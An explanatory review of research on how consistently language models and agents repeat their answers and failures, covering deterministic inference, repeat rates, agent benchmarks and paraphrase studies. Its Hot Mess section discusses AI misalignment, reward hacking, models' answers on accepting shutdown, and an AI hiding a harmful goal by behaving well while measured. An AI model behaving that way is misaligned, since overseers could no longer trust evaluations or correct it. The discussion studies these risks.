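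The rounding matters only at a near tie between two possible next tokens (words or parts of words). To see how often that happens, Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The first 102 tokens were the same every time. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". By 1,000 tokens, there were 80 different versions of the answer, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

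Answers with different wording can still get the same grade. Queens is part of New York City, so someone grading a quiz question about Feynman's birthplace would mark all 1,000 answers correct.

The company's fix makes the order of additions independent of the batch size. For example, its software always cuts a sum of 1,000 items into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, instead of dividing it equally among however many processors are free. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a test with a smaller model on one chip, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after some improvement. Thinking Machines Lab attributes much of the slowdown to unoptimized code. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*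 (2025) announced a version of the fix for SGLang, a widely available program for running models.

The fix makes answers repeatable but not more accurate. It hides a model's uncertainty, as Messing warned that temperature zero does in general. Running the model on a different chip could still reverse a close result.

### How many answers change

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured how much this variation affects test results. They ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at zero, a fixed sampling seed and identical prompts. For each task, they counted the questions on which all ten responses matched word for word and those on which all ten chose the same option. The results for GPT-4o when given a few solved examples in the prompt show how different the two counts can be.

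| Task | Same text in all 10 runs | Same answer in all 10 runs | Right in all 10 runs | Right in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation (does a path end where it began?) | 46% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Humorous misspellings of band and film names | 0% | 95.2% | 88.4% | 93.2% |
| European history | 9.1% | 81.2% | 72.1% | 89.1% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 89.0% |
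| College mathematics | 0% | 50% | 44% | 88% |

On the first two tasks, the wording changed often but the answer rarely did. In accounting and mathematics, many of the answers changed too.

On the 100-question mathematics test, GPT-4o got 44 questions right in every run and 12 wrong in every run, and its results on the other 44 varied. The median score was 69, so a typical run had 31 failures, made up of the 12 questions it always got wrong and 19 of the 44 that varied. The repeat rate was between about 0.62 and 0.85 (an error-incoherence of 0.15 to 0.38), depending on how evenly those 19 failures were spread over the 44 questions. It would have been 0.31 if all questions had been equally hard. Most failures therefore recurred when the researchers asked again, but a substantial minority did not.

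GPT-4o failed 12 questions in all ten runs, but not always with the same wrong answer. It chose the same option every time on 50 questions, and 44 of those answers were right, so it repeated the same wrong answer on only six. On the other six questions it always failed, its wrong answer varied between runs.

On some tasks, total scores also varied by 5 to 15 points between the best and worst of ten runs, even though the setting should remove randomness. Independent changes on 44 questions would be enough to produce a gap of about 10 points.

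Atil and colleagues could only guess at the cause, because outside companies hosted all five models. When they ran the smallest, Llama-3-8B, on their own machines without the usual methods for speeding up a server, its answers no longer varied. This fits the explanation that Thinking Machines Lab published later. They also found that longer responses were less consistent, probably because each additional token is another chance for a near tie. Some of the variation may come from the scoring, however, because the program that extracted the chosen option from each response relied on many fixed rules and could have missed a correct answer in an unexpected form.

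### Model size and consistent mistakes

Most people use models at temperatures above zero, where sampling adds its own variation. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models each question ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Of these models, 23 were small (2 to 8 billion parameters) and three were medium-sized (50 to 80 billion). The models replied with the letter of an option, and the researchers counted an answer as consistent if at least nine of the ten letters matched.

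Small models typically answered between 50 and 85 percent of questions consistently. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the three medium-sized models answered 96 to 99 percent of questions consistently at their best temperatures. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is mostly a problem of small models.

The table gives their results for three of the models. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the approximate share of all failures that occurred on questions with a consistent wrong answer.

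| Model and temperature | Overall accuracy | Questions answered consistently | Accuracy of consistent answers | Failures that were consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 0.3 | 64.5% | 79% | 73% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 1.0 | 61.6% | 50% | 86% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 0.3 | 80.5% | 98% | 81% | 92% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 1.0 | 80.5% | 94% | 83% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, 0.3 | 82.6% | 96% | 84% | 86% |
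| Qwen2.5-72B, 1.0 | 82.3% | 87% | 88% | 56% |

The larger models are more accurate, but when they are wrong, they usually give the same wrong answer again, so repeating a question is a poor way to check them. When Llama-3.3-70B gives the same answer nine or ten times at temperature 0.3, that answer is right 81 percent of the time, hardly more often than its answers overall. Agreement is much more informative for the 8-billion-parameter model at temperature 1.0. Its consistent answers are right 86 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for its answers overall, but it answers only half the questions consistently.

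Raising the temperature makes the check stricter, because only answers the model strongly prefers stay the same across ten draws. The stricter check helped on general knowledge but usually not on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from a US medical licensing exam. BioMistral-7B, a model fine-tuned on medical text, answered 75 percent of the MedQA questions consistently at temperature 0.3, but only about a third of those answers were right. Suitable training can also make a small model very consistent. Another medical model, medllama3-v20, reached 96 percent consistency on the same test.

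The standard for consistency is looser than Pinhanez and colleagues suggest. They equate nine matching answers out of ten with a 99 percent success rate, but a model that gives the same answer only 90 percent of the time would meet that standard in about 74 percent of trials. The evidence on model size also comes from only three medium-sized models. The researchers add that larger models may have seen more of the test questions in training, which would make their answers look more stable than they would be on new questions.

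The conclusion about size may also depend on the length of the answer. Both studies tested Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. Pinhanez and colleagues found it consistent on 98 or 99 percent of questions, even with sampling. Atil and colleagues found that at temperature zero it gave the same answer in all ten runs on only 7 to 85 percent of questions, depending on the task. The tasks and the standard of agreement differed, but much of the gap probably arose because Pinhanez and colleagues asked for a single letter, while Atil and colleagues had to extract the answer from longer text. High consistency on one-letter answers is weak evidence of consistency on tasks that take hundreds or thousands of tokens.

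Chatbots can also be inconsistent on true-or-false questions. *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* (The Brighter Side of News) describes an experiment in which researchers asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of a set of hypotheses was true or false. In 2025, it was right all ten times on 72.9 percent of them, up from 66.3 percent a year earlier. On some hypotheses it answered "true" five times and "false" five times. The kind of error was much more predictable, because ChatGPT usually called false hypotheses true and identified them correctly only 16.4 percent of the time.

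### Agents that repeat a whole task

Small differences between runs can grow larger when a model works as an agent. If it searches for something slightly different, it gets different pages back, and its next step depends on what those pages contain. The broadest recent test is by Rabanser and colleagues, who ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents. The models dated from early 2024 to 2026, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

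Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In tau-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative and can change bookings or issue refunds. Earlier work had found errors, such as wrong official answers, in 24 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times.

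Their measure of outcome consistency starts from p, the share of the five attempts that succeed:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time or fails every time. Four successes in five attempts score (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, as does one success, while three successes score 0.04. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one with a 60 percent chance of success on every task would score 0.04 if that chance were measured exactly.

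Outcome consistency is closely related to the noise floor, because (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), which is one minus twice the expected flip rate between two runs. An exact score of 0.7 therefore means that about 15 percent of tasks change outcome from one run to the next. Estimating the score from five attempts makes an agent look a little more consistent than it is. A task that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but with five attempts it scores 0.2 on average, because chance makes the split between successes and failures uneven.

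Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, with agents often solving a task on some attempts but not others. The newest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. When Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency with their measures of robustness and predictability, they found moderate progress over two years on tau-bench and hardly any on GAIA, although accuracy had risen substantially. They suggest that tau-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behavior easier. But the tau-bench scores cover only 26 tasks, so a single extra failure on a task the agent otherwise always solves lowers its outcome consistency by about 0.025.

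Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, so that any variation would come from sources such as the server arithmetic. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't offer that setting, so they ran with the providers' defaults, and some of their variation may come from ordinary sampling. They were still generally more reliable than the other models. The researchers warn that the study may overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to perform best.

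From one attempt to the next, an agent tended to use similar kinds of action but in a different order. The amount of computing it used also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Two successful attempts can therefore need very different amounts of computing, and a developer who has checked one hasn't necessarily seen how the agent will carry out the next.

### Are smaller models more consistent?

Unlike Pinhanez and colleagues, Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They attribute this to larger models being able to solve a task in more ways, which makes their attempts differ more. This is plausible for the order of actions, but for success and failure, the consistency formula itself may explain part of the pattern.

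An agent with a 10 percent chance of success on every task would score 0.64 because it nearly always fails, while one with a 60 percent chance would score 0.04. The weaker agent looks far more consistent, even though all tasks are equally hard for each agent and the intraclass correlation is zero for both. If smaller models fail more tasks, that alone may explain some of their apparent consistency. Comparing each agent's repeat rate with its average failure rate would show whether larger models really have less stable failure sets.

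The results by difficulty fit this reading. GAIA sorts its tasks into three levels, and consistency usually rose or fell steadily from the easiest level to the hardest, depending on the model. If agents nearly always succeeded on easy tasks and nearly always failed on hard ones, results would probably vary most at the middle level. The steady trends could arise if a weak agent's success rate falls from about half on easy tasks to almost nothing on hard ones, making it more consistent, while a strong agent's falls from nearly 100 percent to about half, making it less consistent.

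An earlier draft of the paper miscalculated outcome consistency, so anyone comparing these scores with older figures should check which version the older figures come from. Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers in the acknowledgments for finding the mistake.

Their test of rewording is limited in a different way, because it can miss changes in which tasks an agent fails. For each task, they had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of the instructions, then divided the agent's average accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original wording, capping the score at 1. Many models scored below 1, by considerably different amounts, so rewording does make some agents worse on average. But if an agent fails some tasks it passed with the original wording and passes equally many that it failed, it still scores 1. The cap also hides cases in which the paraphrases work better than the original.

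### Agents' confidence in their own work

An inconsistent agent would be easier to use if it could warn people when it had failed. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent, after it finished a task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. They measured the calibration and discrimination of these ratings. Calibration compares average confidence with the success rate, so a well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80 percent of the tasks it rates at 80 percent. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure.

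Calibration doesn't determine how well an agent's confidence ratings distinguish its successes from its failures. An agent that succeeds on 70 percent of tasks and reports 70 percent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which results to check. An agent whose ratings are all too high can still be useful if its failures get lower ratings than its successes, because a person can review the results with the lowest ratings.

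Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well on both benchmarks. Discrimination has generally improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Both properties were somewhat weaker on GAIA's harder tasks. Errors in a benchmark can distort these results, because an agent that solves a task correctly looks overconfident if the official answer is wrong. Removing the faulty tau-bench tasks raised calibration scores but did not reliably improve consistency.

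For someone deciding whether to accept a particular result, discrimination matters more than calibration. It also helps to rate the result after the attempt rather than predict it beforehand. If a model succeeds on three of five attempts at a task, a prediction based on the task alone cannot identify the two failures, but a later rating can take into account anything that went wrong during each attempt. The GAIA results suggest that the newest agents are still not reliably better at noticing such problems.

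### The same questions every day for ten weeks

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its staff then assessed repeated responses to 22 of the questions by hand. Some of these were simple factual questions, and others dealt with contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff counted a chatbot as consistent if it gave materially the same answer over time and when they asked in different ways, so a change in the answer's wording alone didn't count against it.

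Many of the answers were accurate and reliable. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only "a handful of cases", including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Other errors followed patterns. Several models described rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and some presented outdated information as current. A user who knew these patterns could check any answer about local rules or recent changes, even without having seen the chatbot fail on the same question.

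Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots change their answers, and over ten weeks answers can change for reasons other than sampling. In a separate trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims spreading online and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots gave corrected answers within days, often citing Full Fact's own articles, while others continued to give wrong information. A chatbot that can find new articles may change its answer because better information has appeared. Ten runs on the same afternoon would not reveal this kind of change.

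## How much of a model's error repeats: the Hot Mess study

The share of a model's error that repeats has become part of an argument about AI safety. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned the assumption that a very capable AI would consistently pursue a single goal, even if it was the wrong one. Humans are highly intelligent but often behave in inconsistent and self-defeating ways. An advanced AI might likewise cause harm without pursuing any consistent goal.

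Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They measured how much of a model's error is the same mistake every time, how much varies between attempts, and how this balance changes with longer tasks and larger models. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, works at Anthropic.

### Bias and variance on one question

Statisticians split average squared error into two parts. Squared bias measures how far the average outcome is from the correct one, and variance measures how widely individual outcomes scatter around that average.

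Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question ten times and gets it wrong six times. If each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer as 0, the average outcome is 0.6. The ideal is 0, so the squared bias is 0.6² = 0.36. Six outcomes are 0.4 above the average and four are 0.6 below it, so the variance is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. These add up to 0.6, the failure rate, so variance makes up 40 percent of the error. If the model had been wrong all ten times, all of the error would be bias.

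For a whole set of questions, Hägele and colleagues define

error-incoherence = (sum of the variances) ÷ (sum of the errors)

In general, a question with failure rate f has an error of f, a squared bias of f² and a variance of f − f². Putting these into the formula gives

error-incoherence = (sum of f − sum of f²) ÷ (sum of f) = 1 − repeat rate

This connection follows from Hägele and colleagues' formula whenever each outcome is either right or wrong and the error is squared, though they don't draw it. Since the repeat rate can't be lower than the average failure rate, error-incoherence can't be higher than the average accuracy.

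### When the wrong answer also changes

On multiple-choice tests, the researchers also account for which wrong option a model picks, in two ways. The Brier version adds up the squared errors for all the options. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) version, which they use for their main multiple-choice results, is based on the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to the options. Its error is larger when the model gives the correct option a lower probability.

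The table applies both versions to ten single-letter answers to one question, where A is correct. Since the logarithm of zero is infinite, the KL column replaces zero with one in a trillion for the options the model didn't choose, as the paper does.

| Answers given | Right-or-wrong version | Brier version | KL version |
|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B five times, C five times | 0 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
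| A four times, B six times | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| A four times; B, C and D twice each | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| A six times, B four times | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

In the second row, the model fails every time, but its wrong answer changes, so both of the paper's versions give some variance. With single-letter answers, the KL version also behaves rather like a majority vote. If the correct option is clearly the most common answer, nearly all of the error counts as variance.

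A KL value of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half of a model's failures recur. The commercial models in the main results gave a probability for each option instead of a single letter, which makes the effect less extreme, but the KL value still can't be converted directly into a repeat rate. Hägele and colleagues found the same broad trends with the Brier version, which is a little easier to interpret. For single-letter answers, one minus the Brier value is a lower limit on the repeat rate.

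### What the researchers tested

The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. All of them can reason at length before answering.

For multiple choice, the researchers used GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 5,700 general-knowledge questions from MMLU. They put solved examples before each question, drew ten different sets of examples, and collected three answers with each set, for 30 answers per question. The variance therefore reflects both the change of examples and the sampling. With exactly the same prompt each time, failures would, if anything, recur more often than these results suggest.

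The researchers tested finished models, so the results don't include variation from the training seed. They also sampled 100 answers per question from o3-mini and found that 30 were enough for stable averages over the whole test. The figures for single questions did not stabilize in the same way, so the results don't reliably show which questions a model will fail again.

SWE-bench contains real software problems, and small automatic checks called unit tests decide whether a model's code works. Each model attempted 500 problems 30 times. The researchers scored every unit test as passed or failed and squared the error, so error-incoherence is exactly one minus the repeat rate, calculated over unit tests instead of questions, with every problem weighted equally. This repeat rate can differ from the one for whole problems. If an agent always fails exactly one of a problem's two unit tests, and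 each is the one that fails about half the time, it never solves the problem, yet its error-incoherence is 0.5.

The researchers also asked about safety topics, such as whether the model would accept being shut down. For questions without answer options, they turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured only how much the replies varied, because bias can't be measured without a defined correct answer. On one question with two options, about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between them almost every time, but Hägele and colleagues chose that example because its variance was among the highest.

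### Longer attempts are less consistent

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average and divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning and, on SWE-bench, for problems on which the agent took more actions. The paper presents this mainly as trends on plots, and their steepness differs between models. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest but rose most steeply. On GPQA, the Qwen3 models had nearly the same levels and slopes at every size, even though the larger ones were more accurate.

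Models reason longer on harder questions, so reasoning length partly reflects difficulty. A commenter on RobertM's critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), called the result trivially obvious. The commenter argued that harder tasks produce more mistakes and that there is no reason for consistent errors to increase too.

The arithmetic supports this objection less than it seems to. If all questions in a group are equally hard, raising the failure rate from 0.2 to 0.7 lowers error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.3. Error-incoherence can rise with difficulty only if the mix of failure rates changes. For example, an easy group of 100 questions might contain five that always fail and 95 that never do, for an error-incoherence of 0. A harder group might contain 60 questions that fail half the time and 40 that never fail, for an error-incoherence of 0.5. The result therefore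 suggests that failures on easy questions come largely from a few questions that the model persistently fails, while failures on harder questions come more from questions that it sometimes gets right. On multiple-choice tests, more variety among the wrong answers could also contribute to the rise.

To control for differences between questions, the researchers then split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Average accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. On SWE-bench, this means that unit tests had failure rates further from 0% and 100% in the longer attempts. For example, short attempts might always pass one test and always fail another, while long attempts fail each test half the time.

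This is the best evidence in the study that length matters apart from difficulty, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the variation. A model may reason longer on the attempts where several options look equally good. On some questions, a short argument may also be able to support only one answer, while a long one can support several. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much a model reasons, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself caused the variation, a larger budget should have raised error-incoherence. A user is probably best off treating an unusually long attempt as a sign that another attempt might end differently.

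### Larger models make fewer errors of both kinds

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Accuracy improved with size in every group, and fastest on the hardest questions. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, although the researchers describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy.

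Variance can make up a larger share of error even as total error falls. Suppose a small model fails 50 of 100 questions in a typical run, and 30 of those failures recur in the next. A larger model fails 25, of which 10 recur. Error-incoherence rises from 0.4 to 0.6, although the larger model has fewer recurring failures (10 instead of 30) and fewer non-recurring ones (15 instead of 20). The Qwen3 models followed this pattern on the hardest questions, where bias shrank faster than variance. The BERT models that Zhong and colleagues retrained showed a similar pattern, although their variation came from the training seed.

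Wrong official answers may explain part of the fall in error-incoherence on easy questions. The researchers assume the tests contain none. Good models fail mislabeled questions every time, as in McCoy and colleagues' study, and these failures count as bias in the formula. As models improve, mislabeled questions make up more of the few remaining errors on easy tests, which lowers error-incoherence even if the models' consistency doesn't change.

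The researchers repeated the analysis on two other model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions again tended to rise with model size, except for Llama 3 on MMLU. RobertM points out that for Gemma 3 it fell in four of the five difficulty groups and rose only slightly in the fifth. RobertM also accuses the paper's abstract of selective emphasis for stressing the cases in which larger models are more incoherent. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison show a robust positive relation between intelligence and incoherence.

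Those two settings provide little evidence about whether language models repeat their failures. One is a survey from Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 post, in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but the rankings measure people's impressions.

In the other setting, the researchers trained very small networks (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. But these networks ran at temperature zero, so starting again from the same point should give the same path. The variance comes from differences between starting points, so it is more like variation between questions than variation between repeated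 answers to the same question.

After the critique, Hägele and colleagues revised their summary of the study to describe the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent", which is a fair description of the evidence. They consider their result on length the most robust.

### Averaging removes only the variance

In one experiment, the researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question. They averaged the probabilities from groups of up to 32 answers and compared the averages. Variance was inversely proportional to group size and bias stayed the same, as theory predicts.

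The earlier question had a squared bias of 0.36 and a variance of 0.24. Averaging four attempts cuts the variance to 0.06, so the error falls from 0.60 to 0.42 and error-incoherence from 0.40 to 0.14. With 32 attempts, the error is still about 0.37, nearly all of it from bias.

Taking the most common answer can even make a model fail more often on such a question. If a model chooses between two options and is wrong 60 percent of the time, the majority of three answers is wrong about 65 percent of the time. If it is wrong 40 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about 35 percent of the time. Voting therefore makes failures either rarer or more persistent, depending on whether the model's usual answer is right. *from drift to hot mess failures variance in long horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a comparable effect of prompts, in which a looser prompt can lead a model to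 fall back on a generic response that is more stable between runs but can be wrong in all of them.

Agents often can't use averaging. A person can collect several answers to a question and compare them, but an agent that has deleted a file or sent a payment can't go back and try again.

### From these errors to more capable systems

Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. They argue that more capable models will take on longer tasks, and that errors vary more on longer tasks. Making models larger doesn't reliably remove this variation.

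When outcomes are either right or wrong, this trend can't continue into tasks that a model mostly fails. If it fails 70 percent of the unit tests, at least 70 percent of its failures must recur on average, so error-incoherence can't exceed 0.3. Variance can make up most of the error only where the model succeeds at least half the time. Predictions about future systems therefore depend on whether people will mainly give them tasks near the limit of their ability or well beyond it.

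Bias in this sense also does not imply a wrong goal. GPT-4o missed 12 college mathematics questions in all ten of Atil and colleagues' runs, and a lack of ability adequately explains that. RobertM raises the same objection to the experiment with small networks, whose bias came from an inability to follow the path rather than a tendency to seek something else. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a lack of ability could cause a tendency to behave in a particular way. It could, but such a tendency is poor evidence about which goals a more capable system would pursue.

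RobertM also imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It hardly makes any errors, but about 99.9 percent of its error is variance. RobertM sees no reason to conclude that such a model would be safe. Sohl-Dickstein considers this a much better position, because the model would not depart from its intended goal in a consistent way between copies or over time. The two points are compatible, because error-incoherence describes the kind of error that remains. To judge the danger, one must also know how often errors occur and how much harm each one does.

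They disagree more sharply about an AI that hides a harmful goal. RobertM says the paper largely assumes this possibility away. Sohl-Dickstein says such an AI would show up in the measurements as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome people don't want. But it would show up that way only if the test includes situations in which the AI acts on its goal. As RobertM points out later in the discussion, if the AI behaves well whenever researchers are measuring it, they will see only its ordinary mistakes.

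Even an accurate measurement of variation between attempts doesn't show what happens within one attempt. An agent might persistently pursue a harmful goal in every run, but a different goal each time. Its outcomes would vary widely, but each run could be dangerous. In the comments on RobertM's critique, a co-author of the study conceded that "coherence" had been a confusing name and suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". The co-author added that the study had not examined whether errors within a single transcript are related.

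The measure doesn't identify causes either. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, distinguishes an agent that loses track of earlier information, one that never looks for information it needs, and one that has the information but makes a bad choice. The post predicts that lost information explains most of the variation in long attempts, and suggests repeating the relevant information just before the decision to see whether the failure disappears. It offers no data, but the test would be useful because a failure caused by lost information might be easier to fix than a random one.

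Hägele and colleagues' conclusion may not extend to models trained on a badly chosen objective. Their tasks had well-defined correct outcomes, so they believe that training toward the wrong objective played no meaningful part in their results. They worry that when a model is trained on such an objective, bias will come to dominate as the model gets better at pursuing it. They conclude that their findings make it relatively more important to work on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted.

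Sohl-Dickstein defends extrapolating from small systems because regular relations between model size and total error have often held in much larger models. Predictions based on the split between bias and variance are less reliable, because the split's trend with size is noisy on the hardest questions and differs between model families.

The models are also more than a year old. Hägele and colleagues describe them as frontier models as of summer 2025. Rabanser and colleagues still found low outcome consistency in agents as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but they did not divide the errors into bias and variance.

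*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks that require tools, agents sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed in 22.5 percent of the combinations of model and task. In the rest, the agent always succeeded or always failed, although more runs would probably have shown more mixed cases.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs with four models and finds that agents that behave more consistently are generally correct more often. But on the hardest 36 of its 200 questions, agents were often consistently wrong. The paper classes about 70 percent of these cases as genuine, and the scoring method produced the rest.

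This need not contradict the Hot Mess results. The study calls a question hard if the four models' average success rate on it is below 40 percent. With failure rates that high, more than 60 percent of the failures would recur on average even if every model were equally likely to fail every question.

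## Rewording the question

Users who want the same information rarely phrase their questions the same way, so one may see a failure that another doesn't. Researchers study this by writing several paraphrases of each benchmark question and comparing a model's results across them. Average scores usually move by only a few points. It is harder to tell how much the failure set changes, because studies count changes differently and some paraphrases accidentally ask a different question.

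### Thirteen models and four benchmarks

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. SimpleQA has questions with short factual answers, and TruthfulQA has questions that tend to draw answers based on common misconceptions. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH-500 contains harder problems.

GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. Some of its instructions were to change the structure, such as by reordering clauses, and others were to use a particular tone, such as formal or casual. The researchers discarded any paraphrase that shared 80 percent or more of its words with the original. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether the two versions were equivalent questions, and a smaller model to check that each version implied the other. On GSM8K, an average of 8.4 paraphrases per question passed these checks.

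Each model answered each wording once, with sampling switched off. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the result for the original wording differs from the most common result across all wordings. The researchers also counted conflicting sets, which are questions whose wordings produced at least two different results.

Average accuracy across the wordings stayed within 7.3 points of accuracy on the original wording, yet up to 47.55 percent of the sets were conflicting. Faghih and colleagues conclude that stable scores hide a lot of instability.

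The contrast between these two numbers exaggerates the instability. Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out in an average, but both make a set conflicting. A set also counts as conflicting if only one of its nine wordings gives a different result. If a model fails a question 10 percent of the time, whatever the wording, nine wordings have a 61 percent chance of including both a success and a failure. Adding more paraphrases would raise the share of conflicting sets even if the model stayed the same.

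### A changed answer can still be a failure

On the two factual benchmarks, the researchers labeled each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. A model that gives a wrong answer to one wording and declines to answer another therefore counts as inconsistent, although neither response is correct.

This matters most for weak models. Qwen3-1.7B answered only 1.1 percent of the SimpleQA questions correctly, but its mismatch rate was 21.8 percent and 47.2 percent of its sets were conflicting. Nearly all of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, so its failure set hardly changed. The published flip rates imply that only about 1.1 percent of questions changed between correct and not correct, and for 97.6 percent of questions the model got none of the rewordings right. Rephrasing a question would almost never have gotten users a correct answer, though the difference between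 a wrong answer and no answer still matters to them because no answer is less likely to mislead them.

Faghih and colleagues consider the same model's result on TruthfulQA their most striking. Its accuracy was 16.9 percent for both the original wording and the majority result, but its mismatch rate was 23.1 percent. By the published flip rates, about 5.7 percent of questions changed from correct to incorrect and about the same share changed from incorrect to correct, so roughly half of the mismatches were changes between success and failure.

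For mathematics, the mismatch rate counts only changes between right and wrong answers. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0 percent of the GSM8K problems in their original wording and had a mismatch rate of 3.09 percent. After rewording, about 1.8 percent of problems went from right to wrong and 1.3 percent from wrong to right.

The paper's tables are inconsistent about the share of GPT-4.1's GSM8K sets that were conflicting. The main results give 15.05 percent. In one appendix table, the model solved 96.5 percent of problems in at least one rewording and 70.0 percent in all of them, which leaves 26.5 percent with mixed results. In another, it solved 87.2 percent in every rewording, which would leave 9.3 percent.

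The figure of 26.5 percent fits the other measurements best. Two randomly chosen wordings of a problem gave different results about 8 percent of the time. In a conflicting set, two wordings differ at most half the time, so at least 15 percent of the sets must be conflicting. The share is that low only if nearly all the conflicting sets are split evenly. Using the appendix figures also raises the highest share for any model from 47.55 percent to about 65 percent.

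### How many failures survive rewording

The study's most useful figures on the stability of failures cover questions that a model failed in their original wording. The table gives the share of these questions for which failure was also the most common result across wordings, and the share that the model failed in every rewording. Unattempted questions count as failures.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, reworded | Original failures that failed by majority | Original failures that failed in every rewording |
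|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 92.8% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 86.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 77.6% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, SimpleQA | 3.5% | 3.1% | 99.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.8% | 29.6% | 91.5% | 67.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 77.8% | 71.4% | 76.7% | 35.8% |
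| Llama-3-8B, MATH-500 | 30.0% | 26.6% | 93.9% | 77.6% |

Most failures persisted in the majority result, even on GSM8K, where they were least stable. The MATH-500 row for GPT-4.1 is based on only eight failures. A user who rephrased a failed question many times would often get a right answer eventually, but would have to recognize it among the wrong ones.

The repeat rate is 1 − (f/2)/p, where f is the flip rate between two random wordings and p is the average failure rate. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, this gives 1 − 0.04/0.103, or about 0.61, compared with a chance level of 0.10. On MATH-500, it gives about 0.84. Both estimates are rough because the published figures are rounded and the published flip rate includes comparisons of a wording with itself, which makes failures look slightly more stable than they are.

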